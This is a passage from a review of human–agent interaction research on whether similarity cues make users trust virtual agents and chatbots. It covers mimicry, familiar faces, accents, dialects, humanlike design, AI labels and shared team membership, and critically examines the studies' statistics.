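Participants saw the adapted Bob as more like themselves, and this perceived similarity statistically explained why they trusted him more. This fits similarity–attraction, but participants who trusted Bob for his goals might also have described him as similar. The result also doesn't show which adaptation made him seem similar, and sharing half a face may have contributed little. In *Individual’s Social Perception of Virtual Avatars Embodied with Their Habitual Facial Expressions*, participants perceived similarity in avatars with their own habitual facial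 movements, but not in avatars with their facial appearance.

### Agents that move like the user

People unconsciously copy each other's postures and gestures, which psychologists call mimicry. This similarity develops during the interaction, unlike a shared opinion or face. An agent can mimic users without knowing anything about them in advance, by tracking their movements and repeating them a few seconds later.

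In *Trusting digital chameleons* (Verberne, Ham and colleagues, 2013), participants met virtual agents, some of which copied their head movements. In a route planner game, they could plan each route themselves, which was safe, or leave it to the agent, which was risky. Verberne and colleagues describe a version with ten routes, in which the agents that didn't mimic replayed the previous participant's head movements, so they moved just as naturally but not in response to the current participant.

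Participants liked and trusted the mimicking agent more in the route planner game, but not in the investment game. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) reports that mimicry worked with one of the two avatars but not the other. If each game had its own avatar, we can't tell whether the game or the avatar caused the difference.

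Hale and Hamilton tested mimicry more strictly. In their first study, 50 people took turns describing photographs with two life-sized avatars. One avatar mirrored the participant's head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds, and the other followed recorded movements. Participants felt more rapport with the mimicking avatar (0.69 against 0.63 on a sliding scale, *p* = 0.02). But they did not trust it significantly more, see it as significantly more similar, or find the interaction smoother.

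The second study was preregistered and had 40 participants, some European and some East Asian. Each met two avatars with European faces and British accents and two with East Asian faces and Chinese accents. One avatar of each pair mimicked them. Participants then went through a virtual maze in which they could approach the avatars and follow their advice. Neither mimicry nor a shared ethnic background had a significant effect on liking, rapport, stated trust or behaviour in the maze. Participants followed the advice about 63% of the time, regardless of whether the avatar mimicked them or shared their ethnic background.

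Hale and Hamilton's second study is good evidence against a large effect of mimicry or ethnicity, but not against a small one. They concluded that the rapport effect in their first study may have been a false positive, and calculated that 40 people gave the second study a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. But the first study's test statistic implies a chance of only about 50% to 85%, depending on how much noise they removed by showing everyone two pairs of avatars.

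They also excluded everyone who noticed the copying, 11 of 36 people at a one-second delay and 1 of 26 at three seconds. The results therefore apply only to mimicry that users don't notice. People who notice an agent copying them might be charmed or feel mocked.

An avatar can also move in time with the user, which is called synchrony. *Trust in virtual ingroup or outgroup members relies on perceived self–other overlap* reports three experiments with faces that moved either in or out of time with the participant's own. In the first, participants saw ingroup faces of both kinds. Synchrony raised the amount they sent in a trust game and their scores on an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. In the second, which used outgroup faces, synchrony still raised the amount sent but did not affect the implicit test. In the third, each participant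 saw outgroup faces that were either always in time or always out of time, and synchrony affected neither measure.

Participants may have noticed synchrony only by contrast with a face that had just moved out of sync. The third experiment is closer to ordinary use, since most people meet only one version of an agent, but because it compared separate groups of participants, it could also have missed a real effect.

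In *GrooVR*, people drummed alongside an avatar in virtual reality. Those who drummed in time with it reported more affiliation with it, but they didn't behave more trustingly or generously towards it in an economic game. One explanation in the paper is that the game may not make sense to participants because an avatar has no use for money. That would also fit Bob's failure to attract more credits, though not the earlier success of synchrony in a trust game.

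### Agents modelled on someone the user knows

An agent can also resemble someone the user knows. In *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents* (Yang, Guo and Mousas, 2026), participants talked in virtual reality with two AI agents that had equal knowledge of game development. One looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor they knew, and the other had a generic appearance. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

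The agent with Howard's face and voice resembles him rather than his students, and familiarity may not explain its effect either. His students know that he understands game development, so his face and voice suggest that the agent does too. Howard's real features could also have made the agent seem more human than the generic one. Showing both agents to people who have never met Howard would test the second explanation, because the agents would be just as lifelike to them. Asking the agents about a subject outside Howard's expertise would test the first.

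Whatever the cause, the familiar agent gained trust without being any more reliable. The researchers also found that a few distinctive features, such as thick-framed glasses or a hairstyle, were enough to make an agent feel familiar. A designer could therefore borrow someone's credibility with very little information about them.

### Accents

An accent shows where a speaker comes from, as a nationality label on a robot does, so it can also suggest local knowledge. In *Similarity is More Important than Expertise* (2007), Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues tested whether listeners preferred a speaker like themselves or a local expert.

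In one study, 48 American and 48 Swedish students used a website to listen to travel tips about New York or Stockholm, spoken in English with an American or Swedish accent. The tips covered eight topics, including restaurants, nightclubs and museums. They described places that didn't exist, so the researchers could use the same text for both cities by changing only the place names. Students rated the speakers and the information on scales from 1 to 10. The researchers combined ratings for words such as "trustworthy", "honest" and "competent" into one measure, and ratings for words such as "likeable" and "warm" into another.

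| Listeners | Speaker's accent | Trustworthy and competent voice | Likeable voice | Valuable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 6.76 | 6.97 | 6.69 |
| American | Swedish | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.08 |
| Swedish | American | 6.08 | 5.78 | 5.96 |
| Swedish | Swedish | 6.21 | 6.08 | 6.35 |

Each group preferred its own accent on all three measures, and the interaction between the listener's country and the accent was significant each time. But most of the effect on the two voice ratings came from the Americans, whose preference had a *d* of about 0.8 on both, compared with about 0.15 and 0.3 for the Swedes. With 24 listeners per accent in each country, a preference within one country would need a *d* of about 0.6 or more to be significant. The Americans may have found a foreign accent harder to follow. The Swedes had to weigh a shared accent against more fluent English, which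 could explain why they were nearly indifferent.

The paper's title is also a little too strong. Listeners did think that local speakers knew their city better, but only by about 0.7 points out of 10, and for New York the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08), so similarity outweighed only a weak sign of expertise. The tips were also partly a matter of taste, and a Swede in New York might expect another Swede to know which restaurants Swedes enjoy. Dahlbäck and colleagues mention this explanation and suggest testing accents where culture matters less, such as in teaching.

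Dahlbäck and colleagues describe earlier studies that found the same kind of preference. Korean and white American participants rated speakers, and the products they described, more highly when the accent matched the participant's own ethnicity. In another study, Swedes and Americans trusted a voice system more, and admitted more socially undesirable behaviour to it, when it shared their accent. Admitting such behaviour to a system is closer to relying on it than rating it is. There is less evidence on gender. Dahlbäck and colleagues found no effect of the speaker's or listener's gender.

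A shared accent can also be a disadvantage. Niculescu, White and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of English Regional Accents on User Acceptance of Voice User Interfaces*, had 64 Singaporeans compare two virtual help desk assistants that gave identical information. Participants ranked the one with a British accent above the one with a Singaporean accent on speech quality, politeness, ease of dialogue and trustworthiness. Niculescu and colleagues attribute this to cultural biases that outweighed the shared background. The result makes sense if listeners judge an accent by its prestige as well as its closeness to their own. The American students' own accent was probably also the more prestigious one for speaking English, whereas for the Singaporeans the more prestigious accent was the British one.

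An agent's accent may also affect whether people picture it as a person or a piece of technology. Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, had 33 teachers work in groups of three with a voice agent called Phoenix to rank items to save from a sinking ship. Phoenix spoke with a British, Indian or African American accent. Afterwards, participants drew Phoenix as they imagined it. Nine of the ten who had heard the British accent drew a piece of technology, while 12 of the 17 who had heard one of the other accents drew a person. Questionnaire answers about Phoenix's competence, manners and personality did not differ significantly by accent.

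Some accents may therefore make an agent seem more human than others do. Ravi and colleagues suggest that people associate British voices with machines because so many voice assistants and science-fiction computers have them. But each accent came from a single synthetic voice, and a different researcher ran the groups for each accent, so the drawings may reflect the voice or the researcher. The study also didn't test the effect of matching an agent's accent to the user's, since few of the teachers could have shared any of the three accents (24 were white and 26 worked in the United States).

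### Minoritized dialects

Language models can imitate a user's dialect in writing, which should be a strong cue of similarity. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang.

Each participant watched two short videos and answered ten questions about each, such as how many rings a woman was wearing. The questions were hard enough to give participants a reason to want help. An agent that wrote Standard American English helped with one video, and an agent that used the participant's own variety of English helped with the other. Participants saw only the beginning of the agent's answer, such as "Of course, I think it's…" or "Fa sho, I feel like it's…", before choosing whether to use it or work out the answer themselves. They were told that they would gain points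 for relying on a correct answer and lose points for relying on a wrong one.

This is an unusually clean measure of reliance on style because participants never saw the answer, so neither its plausibility nor its agreement with their own opinions could affect their choice. Basoah and colleagues expected people to rely more on the agent that spoke like them.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
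|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the Standard English agent | 72% of questions | 71% of questions |
| Reliance on the matching agent | 68% | 69% |
| Stated trust | higher for Standard English (*d* = 0.19) | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | higher for Standard English (*d* = 0.20) | no significant difference |
| Frustration | lower with Standard English (*d* = 0.22) | lower with Standard English (*d* = 0.25) |
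| Sense of social presence | no significant difference | higher for the matching agent (*d* = 0.23) |
| Preferred the Standard English agent | 70% | 50% |

Speakers of African American English relied on their matching agent significantly less, but only by about a third of a question out of ten. Queer slang speakers also relied on theirs slightly less, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09). They felt more connected to it but did not trust it more, and 32% of their comments mentioned positive emotions, such as "I enjoy being called diva!" Stated trust and reliance were only weakly correlated across both groups and both agents (0.26 to 0.39).

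Participants' comments suggest several reasons why matching didn't help. One is that people who speak a stigmatised dialect can share the wider stereotype that it sounds uneducated. A participant complained that the agent that used African American English sounded as if it couldn't speak "proper English". If this explanation is right, the dialect makes a speaker seem less competent, as the local accent may have done in Singapore, and it would have the same effect for a human adviser.

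Other participants felt that the agent was mocking them. Some felt that it stereotyped Black or LGBTQ+ people, and one disliked the thought that its programmers might not be Black. The problem here is the speaker, because the same words from a friend would be harmless. A related objection is that the agent was inauthentic. A dialect signals that its speaker grew up in a community or belongs to one, and neither can be true of a language model. Using the user's dialect therefore falsely implies that the agent shares the user's group, so actual similarity in language can make the user feel less similar to the agent.

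Participants also expected machines to use a standard register. One wrote that the Standard English agent sounded "normal and like an actual AI", and others found it more professional and easier to understand. Speakers of other dialects seem to share this expectation. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects chose between two chatbot replies, one in dialect as a user would write it and one that the researchers had adapted for an assistant. The speakers preferred the adapted reply in 53% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the dialect, and several called the other version too colloquial or informal for an assistant.

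These explanations have different consequences for design. If the problem is the register, dialect should do better in casual conversation than in a factual quiz, as some participants said. If it is inauthenticity, the same words should be more acceptable from a human adviser who belongs to the group. If it is stigma, changing the speaker or the setting won't help much. Basoah and colleagues used only one kind of task and no human adviser, so they couldn't separate the three explanations.

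The agent's dialect may also have been poor. GPT-4 translated the standard phrases, and other people, who could be of any background, then identified which dialect each phrase came from. They judged only whether a phrase was recognisable, not whether anyone would say it, which favours caricature. The phrase "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be" passed, although "be" in African American English normally marks something habitual, not a single fact about a video. The translations also changed the tone. "I'm fairly certain" became "kinda certain", which sounds less sure, and "I'd be happy to help you with that" became "I'm wit it", which is arguably less warm. Less confident wording could reduce reliance by itself.

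The statistical comparisons also include only participants who said that the matching agent "definitely" used their variety and that the other agent didn't use it at all. The results therefore apply only to people who clearly noticed the difference between the agents, whereas Hale and Hamilton excluded people who noticed the mimicry. A few familiar turns of phrase that users hardly notice could have a different effect from an obvious imitation.

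The agent also used African American English before participants had written anything, and the questions were in Standard English. People usually adapt to each other's way of speaking gradually, moving towards it or holding back from it, which linguists call accommodation. An agent can accommodate a user by picking up the style of their messages. If it greets someone in the dialect because a form lists them as Black, it is guessing how they speak from their race, which would understandably feel insulting even if the guess were right.

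Matching a user's language can also go wrong. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) cites evidence that current chatbots copy their users' style too much, while the reward models that score answers during training are biased against African American English. It argues that speakers of a dialect should decide whether a chatbot replies in it. Their preferences differ. About 30% of the African American English speakers in Basoah and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent that used the dialect, and one was pleased to see an AI write that way for the first time.

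## Humanlike design and the knowledge that the agent is a machine

Basoah and colleagues' dialect experiment suggests that users may expect an AI to sound like a machine, and this expectation could affect how they respond to any cue of similarity. An agent that shares its user's opinions, accent or personality also seems more human, because these are human traits. Before asking what similarity adds, it therefore helps to know what humanlike design does on its own and what changes when users know the agent is a machine.

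Anthropomorphism is the user's response, so two people can anthropomorphize the same agent to different degrees. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to the same GPT-4o chatbot for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it 3.98 on average, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. The chatbot had the same instructions everywhere, so the gap must come from the users, their languages or what they chose to talk about. Some of the gap may not reflect anthropomorphism, since people in some countries give higher ratings whatever the question.

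### The chain from a humanlike cue to reliance

Companies that make humanlike chatbots and critics who worry about them often assume that a cue such as a name or a friendly tone leads users to attribute a mind to the agent, that users then say they trust it, and that this trust leads them to rely on it. The computers-are-social-actors thesis leaves out the attributed mind. Each step is a separate claim, and weak support for any one of them weakens the whole explanation.

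The first link depends on what counts as attributing a mind. Three quarters of the people in the ten countries rated the chatbot as conscious. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and agreed only moderately with human coders.

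The high score for consciousness may be largely due to how the question was worded. On a list of adjectives, "conscious" may mean little more than "alert". By contrast, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes). About 43% chose 1, and the median was 6.

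### Humanlike chatbots in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues independently varied two sets of a chatbot's design cues in an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They told all participants that the chatbot was an AI.

The experiment varied the agent's presentation and its sociability. The humanlike version had a human emoji as its picture and a local name, such as Alex. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and answered promptly in a neutral tone. The sociable version expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable version kept to facts and the task. Adapting to the user's style is a cue of similarity as well as humanlikeness, so even this experiment did not fully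 separate the two.

The cues did make the chatbot seem more human, but people did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. Together, the presentation and sociability cues raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.39 on the five-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. This was about the sum of their separate effects (0.20 for presentation and 0.18 for sociability).

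In the trust game, people sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the data rule out a difference larger than about *d* = 0.11 in either direction. Stated trust did not rise significantly either. People sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot (*d* = 0.25), but it also wrote longer messages, which may have invited more conversation. In the first study, 76% of people said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot than the one they had used.

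### Brazil, Japan and the uncanny valley

Some effects differed between countries, which the average does not show. Brazilians who used more humanlike chatbots wrote more, were more willing to use the chatbot again, saw it more as a potential friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, people who used the version with humanlike presentation but no added sociability were less willing to use it again, saw it less as a potential friend and said they trusted it less.

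Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that culture determines whether humanlike design raises trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on the average effect. They compared three humanlike versions with the machinelike one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of these would be significant by chance alone. Brazil's results are all in the same direction, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence, because someone who would like a chatbot as a friend will probably also want to use it again. The differences in trust that the researchers single out are in what people reported, not in the points they sent.

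The differences in anthropomorphism between countries may be partly noise. The most humanlike chatbot got significantly higher ratings for humanlikeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. If the true effect were a third of a standard deviation in every country, a comparison with 100 people per group would detect it only about 60% of the time. We would then expect three or four significant results out of six, which is consistent with the three observed.

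The researchers suggest that an uncanny valley may explain the findings for Japan. On this hypothesis, people like agents more as they become more humanlike, but liking dips just before full human likeness, when small imperfections make agents eerie. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, treat the hypothesis as a warning about near-human realism. They also cite a meta-analysis in which social cues strengthened people's sense that an agent was a real social partner. The two ideas are compatible, because a face can give a strong sense that somebody is there and still be unsettling.

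A text chatbot with an emoji for a face seems unlikely to fall into the uncanny valley, though. Japanese participants didn't find the most humanlike version significantly more human, and the version they reacted against was not the one with the most humanlike cues. They could also have been reacting to informality. Japanese verb forms mark politeness, so casual language from a stranger may have sounded rude. An experimenter could test this by giving the chatbot a human name and picture but having it write politely.

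### Does an apparent mind make people take advice?

Colombatto and colleagues compared people's beliefs about ChatGPT with their use of its advice. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, who were right about 62% of the time. When the advice conflicted with their answer, people switched to it 58% of the time.

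People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they weren't more likely to take its advice, and if anything were slightly less likely (−0.10). General stated trust correlated with taking advice at 0.41. If attributing consciousness affected advice-taking only by raising general trust, the two should correlate at about +0.10 (0.25 × 0.41), not −0.10.

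The explanation may be that "mind" covers both intelligence and experience. Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities, which fell into clusters for intelligence (such as memory and planning) and experience (such as fear and happiness). They took its advice more often if they rated it as more intelligent, and less often if they attributed more experience to it. This makes sense for a quiz about populations, since answering it takes memory rather than a capacity for guilt. Colombatto and colleagues point out that feelings might matter more for advice about relationships.

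The study didn't vary people's beliefs, so it can't show that those beliefs affect trust. But the weak correlation it found between an apparent mind and stated trust helps explain why the humanlike chatbots gained so little. Their design raised humanlikeness ratings by about 0.32 standard deviations. If those ratings were as closely tied to trust as perceived consciousness was in the American sample, we should expect trust to rise by 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08 standard deviations, too little for an experiment with 600 people per group to detect reliably. Humanlike design may therefore increase trust by making chatbots seem more human, but by too little to matter much.

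### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists often describe impressions of people along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Humanlike design usually adds warmth. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 58 people discuss biology, American history, healthy living or relationships with a Gemini 2.0 chatbot instructed to show one of three levels of warmth and one of three levels of competence. Each person rated all nine combinations on seven-point scales. The table shows how much ratings rose from the lowest level to the highest.

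| Rating | Effect of warmth | Effect of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | +1.31 | no significant effect |
| Stated trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Closeness | +0.76 | +0.41 |
| Similarity to the participant | +1.03 | +0.77 |

Competence had nearly four times the effect of warmth on stated trust. Warmth had a larger effect than competence on closeness, and only warmth significantly affected humanlikeness. All these effects may be inflated, because people who met nine versions in a row probably noticed the differences more than an ordinary user would.

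In the last row, participants felt more similar to the chatbot when it was warm or competent, even though the researchers had not matched it to anybody. Perceived similarity therefore partly reflects a good impression of the chatbot, which is another reason not to treat it as the cause of trust.

Another 57 people interacted with chatbots that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Both kinds made the chatbot seem more human and made people feel closer to it, but only cognitive empathy made it seem more competent and raised stated trust, by about 0.5 points. People may have trusted the chatbot because it seemed to understand the problem, whether or not it also seemed to care.

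Most of these gains came from raising the chatbot's warmth from the lowest level to the middle one, which increased trust by 0.54 points. Raising it from the middle level to the highest added only 0.06 points.

This may explain why warmth failed in another experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

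Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm version added greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. A second variation referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. A keen cook, for example, might have read about flood barriers in terms of a kitchen. Companies might use this technique for the same purpose as similarity, though it isn't quite similarity because the assistant didn't have the hobby.

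The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or references to participants' backgrounds reduced its effect on their confidence in the experts by about 7 points, but an assistant with both cues was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have made it obvious that the assistant was trying to persuade, and that emojis may have made it look less competent. Neither cue detectably changed stated trust. Participants rated even the neutral assistants as fairly warm (4.49 out of 7), so these had not seemed cold to begin with.

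The evidence that warmth does harm is weak, so it is safer to conclude that warmth did not help. The two separate effects were only just significant (*p* = 0.03 for each) and were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. Neither was significant after the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

Reliance hardly varied between versions of the assistant. With each version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. A yes-or-no decision is a coarse measure, so a difference of a few points in confidence may not be enough to change it. Even without friendliness, the plain assistant persuaded more than half of these people to reject the experts' budget.

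### What the label "AI" does to closeness

All these participants knew that they were dealing with a machine. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, researchers need to keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what people believe about it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, did this with 492 students in Germany.

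Each student participant exchanged written answers to eight questions with a partner. The questions covered either small talk or more intimate subjects, such as their most treasured memory. The partner's answers came either from one of six real students, who had written them earlier in a laboratory, or from one of six fictional students generated by Google's PaLM 2 model. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness.

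When participants thought that every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real students (3.85) after the intimate questions. After small talk they felt slightly closer to the real students, but the difference wasn't significant. The AI's answers to the intimate questions contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. The comparison was a little unfair to the real students, who wrote their answers without seeing the participant's and so couldn't respond to them as they would in a conversation. The AI didn't see the participant's answers either, but this may have mattered less for its fluent disclosures as an invented student.

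The researchers told other students, who all got the intimate questions, that their partner was an AI. These students felt less close to the partner than those who thought it was human (3.72 against 4.17, *d* ≈ 0.24) and wrote shorter answers. Their closeness still rose by about one point over the conversation, compared with 1.2 points in the other group.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", a stronger claim than the results support. The published averages imply that the AI's lead shrank from 0.63 points to roughly 0.05 when participants believed they were talking to an AI. But the test of whether the label changed the lead was not significant (*p* = 0.155), so the difference could be due to chance.

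Kleinert and colleagues also planned to compare trust, but 47% of participants sent the maximum amount in the trust game. That left too little variation to analyse, so their results concern only closeness.

### What the label does when money is at stake

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT decide on behalf of a real person, who kept the winnings, because a machine has no use for money. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games.

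People treated a partner worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for that partner. In a trust game with only two choices, 62% trusted the AI, compared with 74% who trusted a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, average offers fell from 4.81 to 4.53. People said that they found the AI less trustworthy, and that they cared less about equality when it was deciding, even though a human received the money either way.

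People who did not know whether they were playing with a human or ChatGPT treated their partner as well as people who knew treated a human, even though they expected many people to hand their decisions to the AI. This suggests that suspicion alone does little damage. However, those who didn't know made only one decision, while those who knew made two side by side, one for a human partner and one for an AI, which encourages them to treat the two differently.

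Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 Americans in groups of three to divide 12 points worth money. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and nobody knew their own label. Any difference in how players with the two labels fared therefore came from how others treated them.

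In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 against £0.88). They joined slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. Proposers who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered the AI about 0.8 points less than the human. When both opponents had the same label, the AIs still got about 0.5 points less than the humans. The penalty therefore seems to be larger when proposers can compare the two directly, but it doesn't seem to depend on that comparison.

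The penalty did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. It was also about the same when participants were told that the AI was acting for a person (£0.15 a round) instead of for itself (£0.16). Low offers don't necessarily show distrust, though, since people may have expected a machine to accept a bad deal or felt no guilt about offering one.

Zhou and colleagues combined the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an agent that performed equally well. People were less generous towards agents, felt less moral concern for them, and saw them as less competent and likeable. They still trusted agents about as much as humans, although the results for stated trust varied a lot between studies. The researchers searched for studies in February 2024, so few of them can have involved today's chatbots.

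Trust games also measure generosity, which people seem to withhold from machines, so some of the drop from 74% to 62% may not be a loss of trust. A user might offer a travel assistant a poor deal but still believe what it says about hotels.

### What a similarity cue has to overcome

Labeling an agent as a machine might lower trust in similar and dissimilar agents equally, or it might narrow the gap between them. An equal drop would preserve the benefit of similarity. For example, if 74% of people trusted a human stranger, 62% trusted a machine, and a shared opinion added 5 points to either, then 67% would trust a machine that shared their opinion. That is more than the 62% who would trust other machines, but still less than the 74% who would trust a dissimilar human. An equal drop would not affect a company's choice between two versions of its assistant, but a narrower gap could.

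Similarity still has an effect when people know they are talking to an AI, as all the participants did in the experiments by Eder and colleagues and by Castiello and colleagues. But neither team ran the same conversations with the AI labeled as human, so we can't tell how much larger the effects would have been.

Dvorak and colleagues let people personalize the AI that acted for them through seven choices, such as introversion or extroversion. Other players thought that the personalized AI reflected its owner better, but they treated it no better. The personalization matched the AI to its owner rather than to the player who had to trust it, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of similarity to the user.

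Labeling an agent as a machine should weaken some kinds of similarity more than others. A machine can hold a position on taxes in roughly the sense that matters to a user, because it can state and defend it, but it can't have grown up in the user's town. This is one reason a borrowed dialect can seem inauthentic. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, the partners introduced themselves as 25-year-old students, which gave them something in common with most participants who believed it. Participants who knew that the partner was an AI also knew that this shared student life was fictional. Cues that depend on life experience may therefore work only if users forget, at least for a moment, that the agent hasn't had that experience.

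A similarity cue can also reduce trust if it makes the agent look less capable. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, going from coldest to warmest raised stated trust about a quarter as much as going from least to most competent. A familiar accent or a remark about a user's hobby could easily lose more trust than it gains if it makes an assistant seem friendlier but slightly less professional.

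## Agents placed in the user's group

Labeling a partner "AI" can change how people treat it, even when its behavior stays the same. A team name is also just a label, and it can place an agent in the user's group without giving it the user's opinions, a familiar accent or a human face. If the name alone made people trust the agent more, neither resemblance nor humanlike design could explain the increase.

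### Minimal groups and social identity

Psychologists isolate the effect of group membership by creating minimal groups, a procedure Henri Tajfel and his colleagues introduced in 1971. An experimenter asks people to do something trivial, such as choosing between paintings, or tosses a coin, and then tells them which group they are in. Participants then rate strangers or divide rewards between them, knowing only which group each stranger belongs to. Members of a minimal group have no common history and usually never meet, yet they tend to favour their own group. Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, cite experiments that produced this ingroup bias with shirt colours, token shapes and ratings of paintings.

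Tajfel and John Turner explained the bias with social identity theory. People take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they have a motive to see those groups as better than others. The theory implies that people who identify strongly with a group should favour it more and care most about the qualities the group prides itself on. Steain and colleagues describe a study of military cadets who favoured fellow cadets much more for loyalty and toughness than for punctuality.

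This motive belongs to the user, so the theory only requires the user to count the machine as a member whose qualities reflect on the group, even if the machine has no feelings. A rival explanation is that people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them back. This would apply less easily to machines, because the user would have to believe that a machine knows which group it belongs to and favours that group's members.

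People who are grouped because they like the same painter resemble each other slightly. To test the effect of a shared group without that similarity, experimenters need to group people at random, for example by coin toss, and tell them so. In studies with agents, experimenters have often given participants a reason for the grouping instead.

### A computer on the blue team

Social identity research began with abstract categories, but researchers have also applied it to groups with a job to do, as *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) explains. Members of a work team share a name and depend on each other. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested these two features separately. They had 56 students do the desert survival exercise, which involves ranking 12 items by their importance for staying alive. Half of the students heard that they were on the "blue team" with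 a "blue computer", and the other half heard that each of them was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of this, half expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected an evaluation of their own work alone.

The students discussed each item with the computer by typing and then ranked the items again. The computer derived its ranking from the student's first ranking by a fixed rule, so that the student's second item, for example, became its fifth. The computer therefore disagreed with every student to the same degree, and it gave the same information in every condition.

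Nass and colleagues published the test statistics without the averages, so the table converts those statistics into approximate standardized differences. The figures for the shared name show the size of a difference but not its direction, because the test statistic gives only the size.

| Measure | Shared name | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Perceived similarity to the computer | 0.04 | 0.87 |
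| Own cooperativeness | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Quality of its information | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Friendliness of its information | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Moving one's final ranking towards the computer's | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The shared evaluation significantly raised all seven measures, while the shared name had no significant effect on any of them. Students who were evaluated together with the computer also relied on it more, moving their rankings closer to its advice. They may have done so without feeling any loyalty to it, because a student who expects a joint evaluation might reasonably think that matching rankings will look better.

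Perceived similarity rose even though the computer initially was no more like one group of students than another. This is the experiment's best evidence that sharing a group with an agent can make it seem similar. However, two of the six questions behind the score concerned the student's final ranking, which had moved closer to the computer's, so the score partly reflected actual similarity.

The label may have had a small effect that the study missed. Nass and colleagues argued that the small sample didn't explain the label's failure, because its test statistics were all below 1. But with 28 students on each side of the comparison, a label with a true *d* of 0.3 would produce a statistic below 1 on any one measure more than 40% of the time. Seeing this on all seven measures makes only a large effect unlikely. Nass and colleagues also suggested that a label might work only when it makes people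 feel that they depend on each other. If so, telling students that they would be judged alone would have cancelled its effect, and might do so between humans too.

### Robots from home and abroad

Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt tested the effect of a robot's nationality in *Social categorization of social robots* (2012). According to Jarrett's *Robot prejudice* (2012), 78 German students saw identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin and came from Germany, and half that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. Students rated Armin as warmer and better designed, attributed more of a mind to it, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it.

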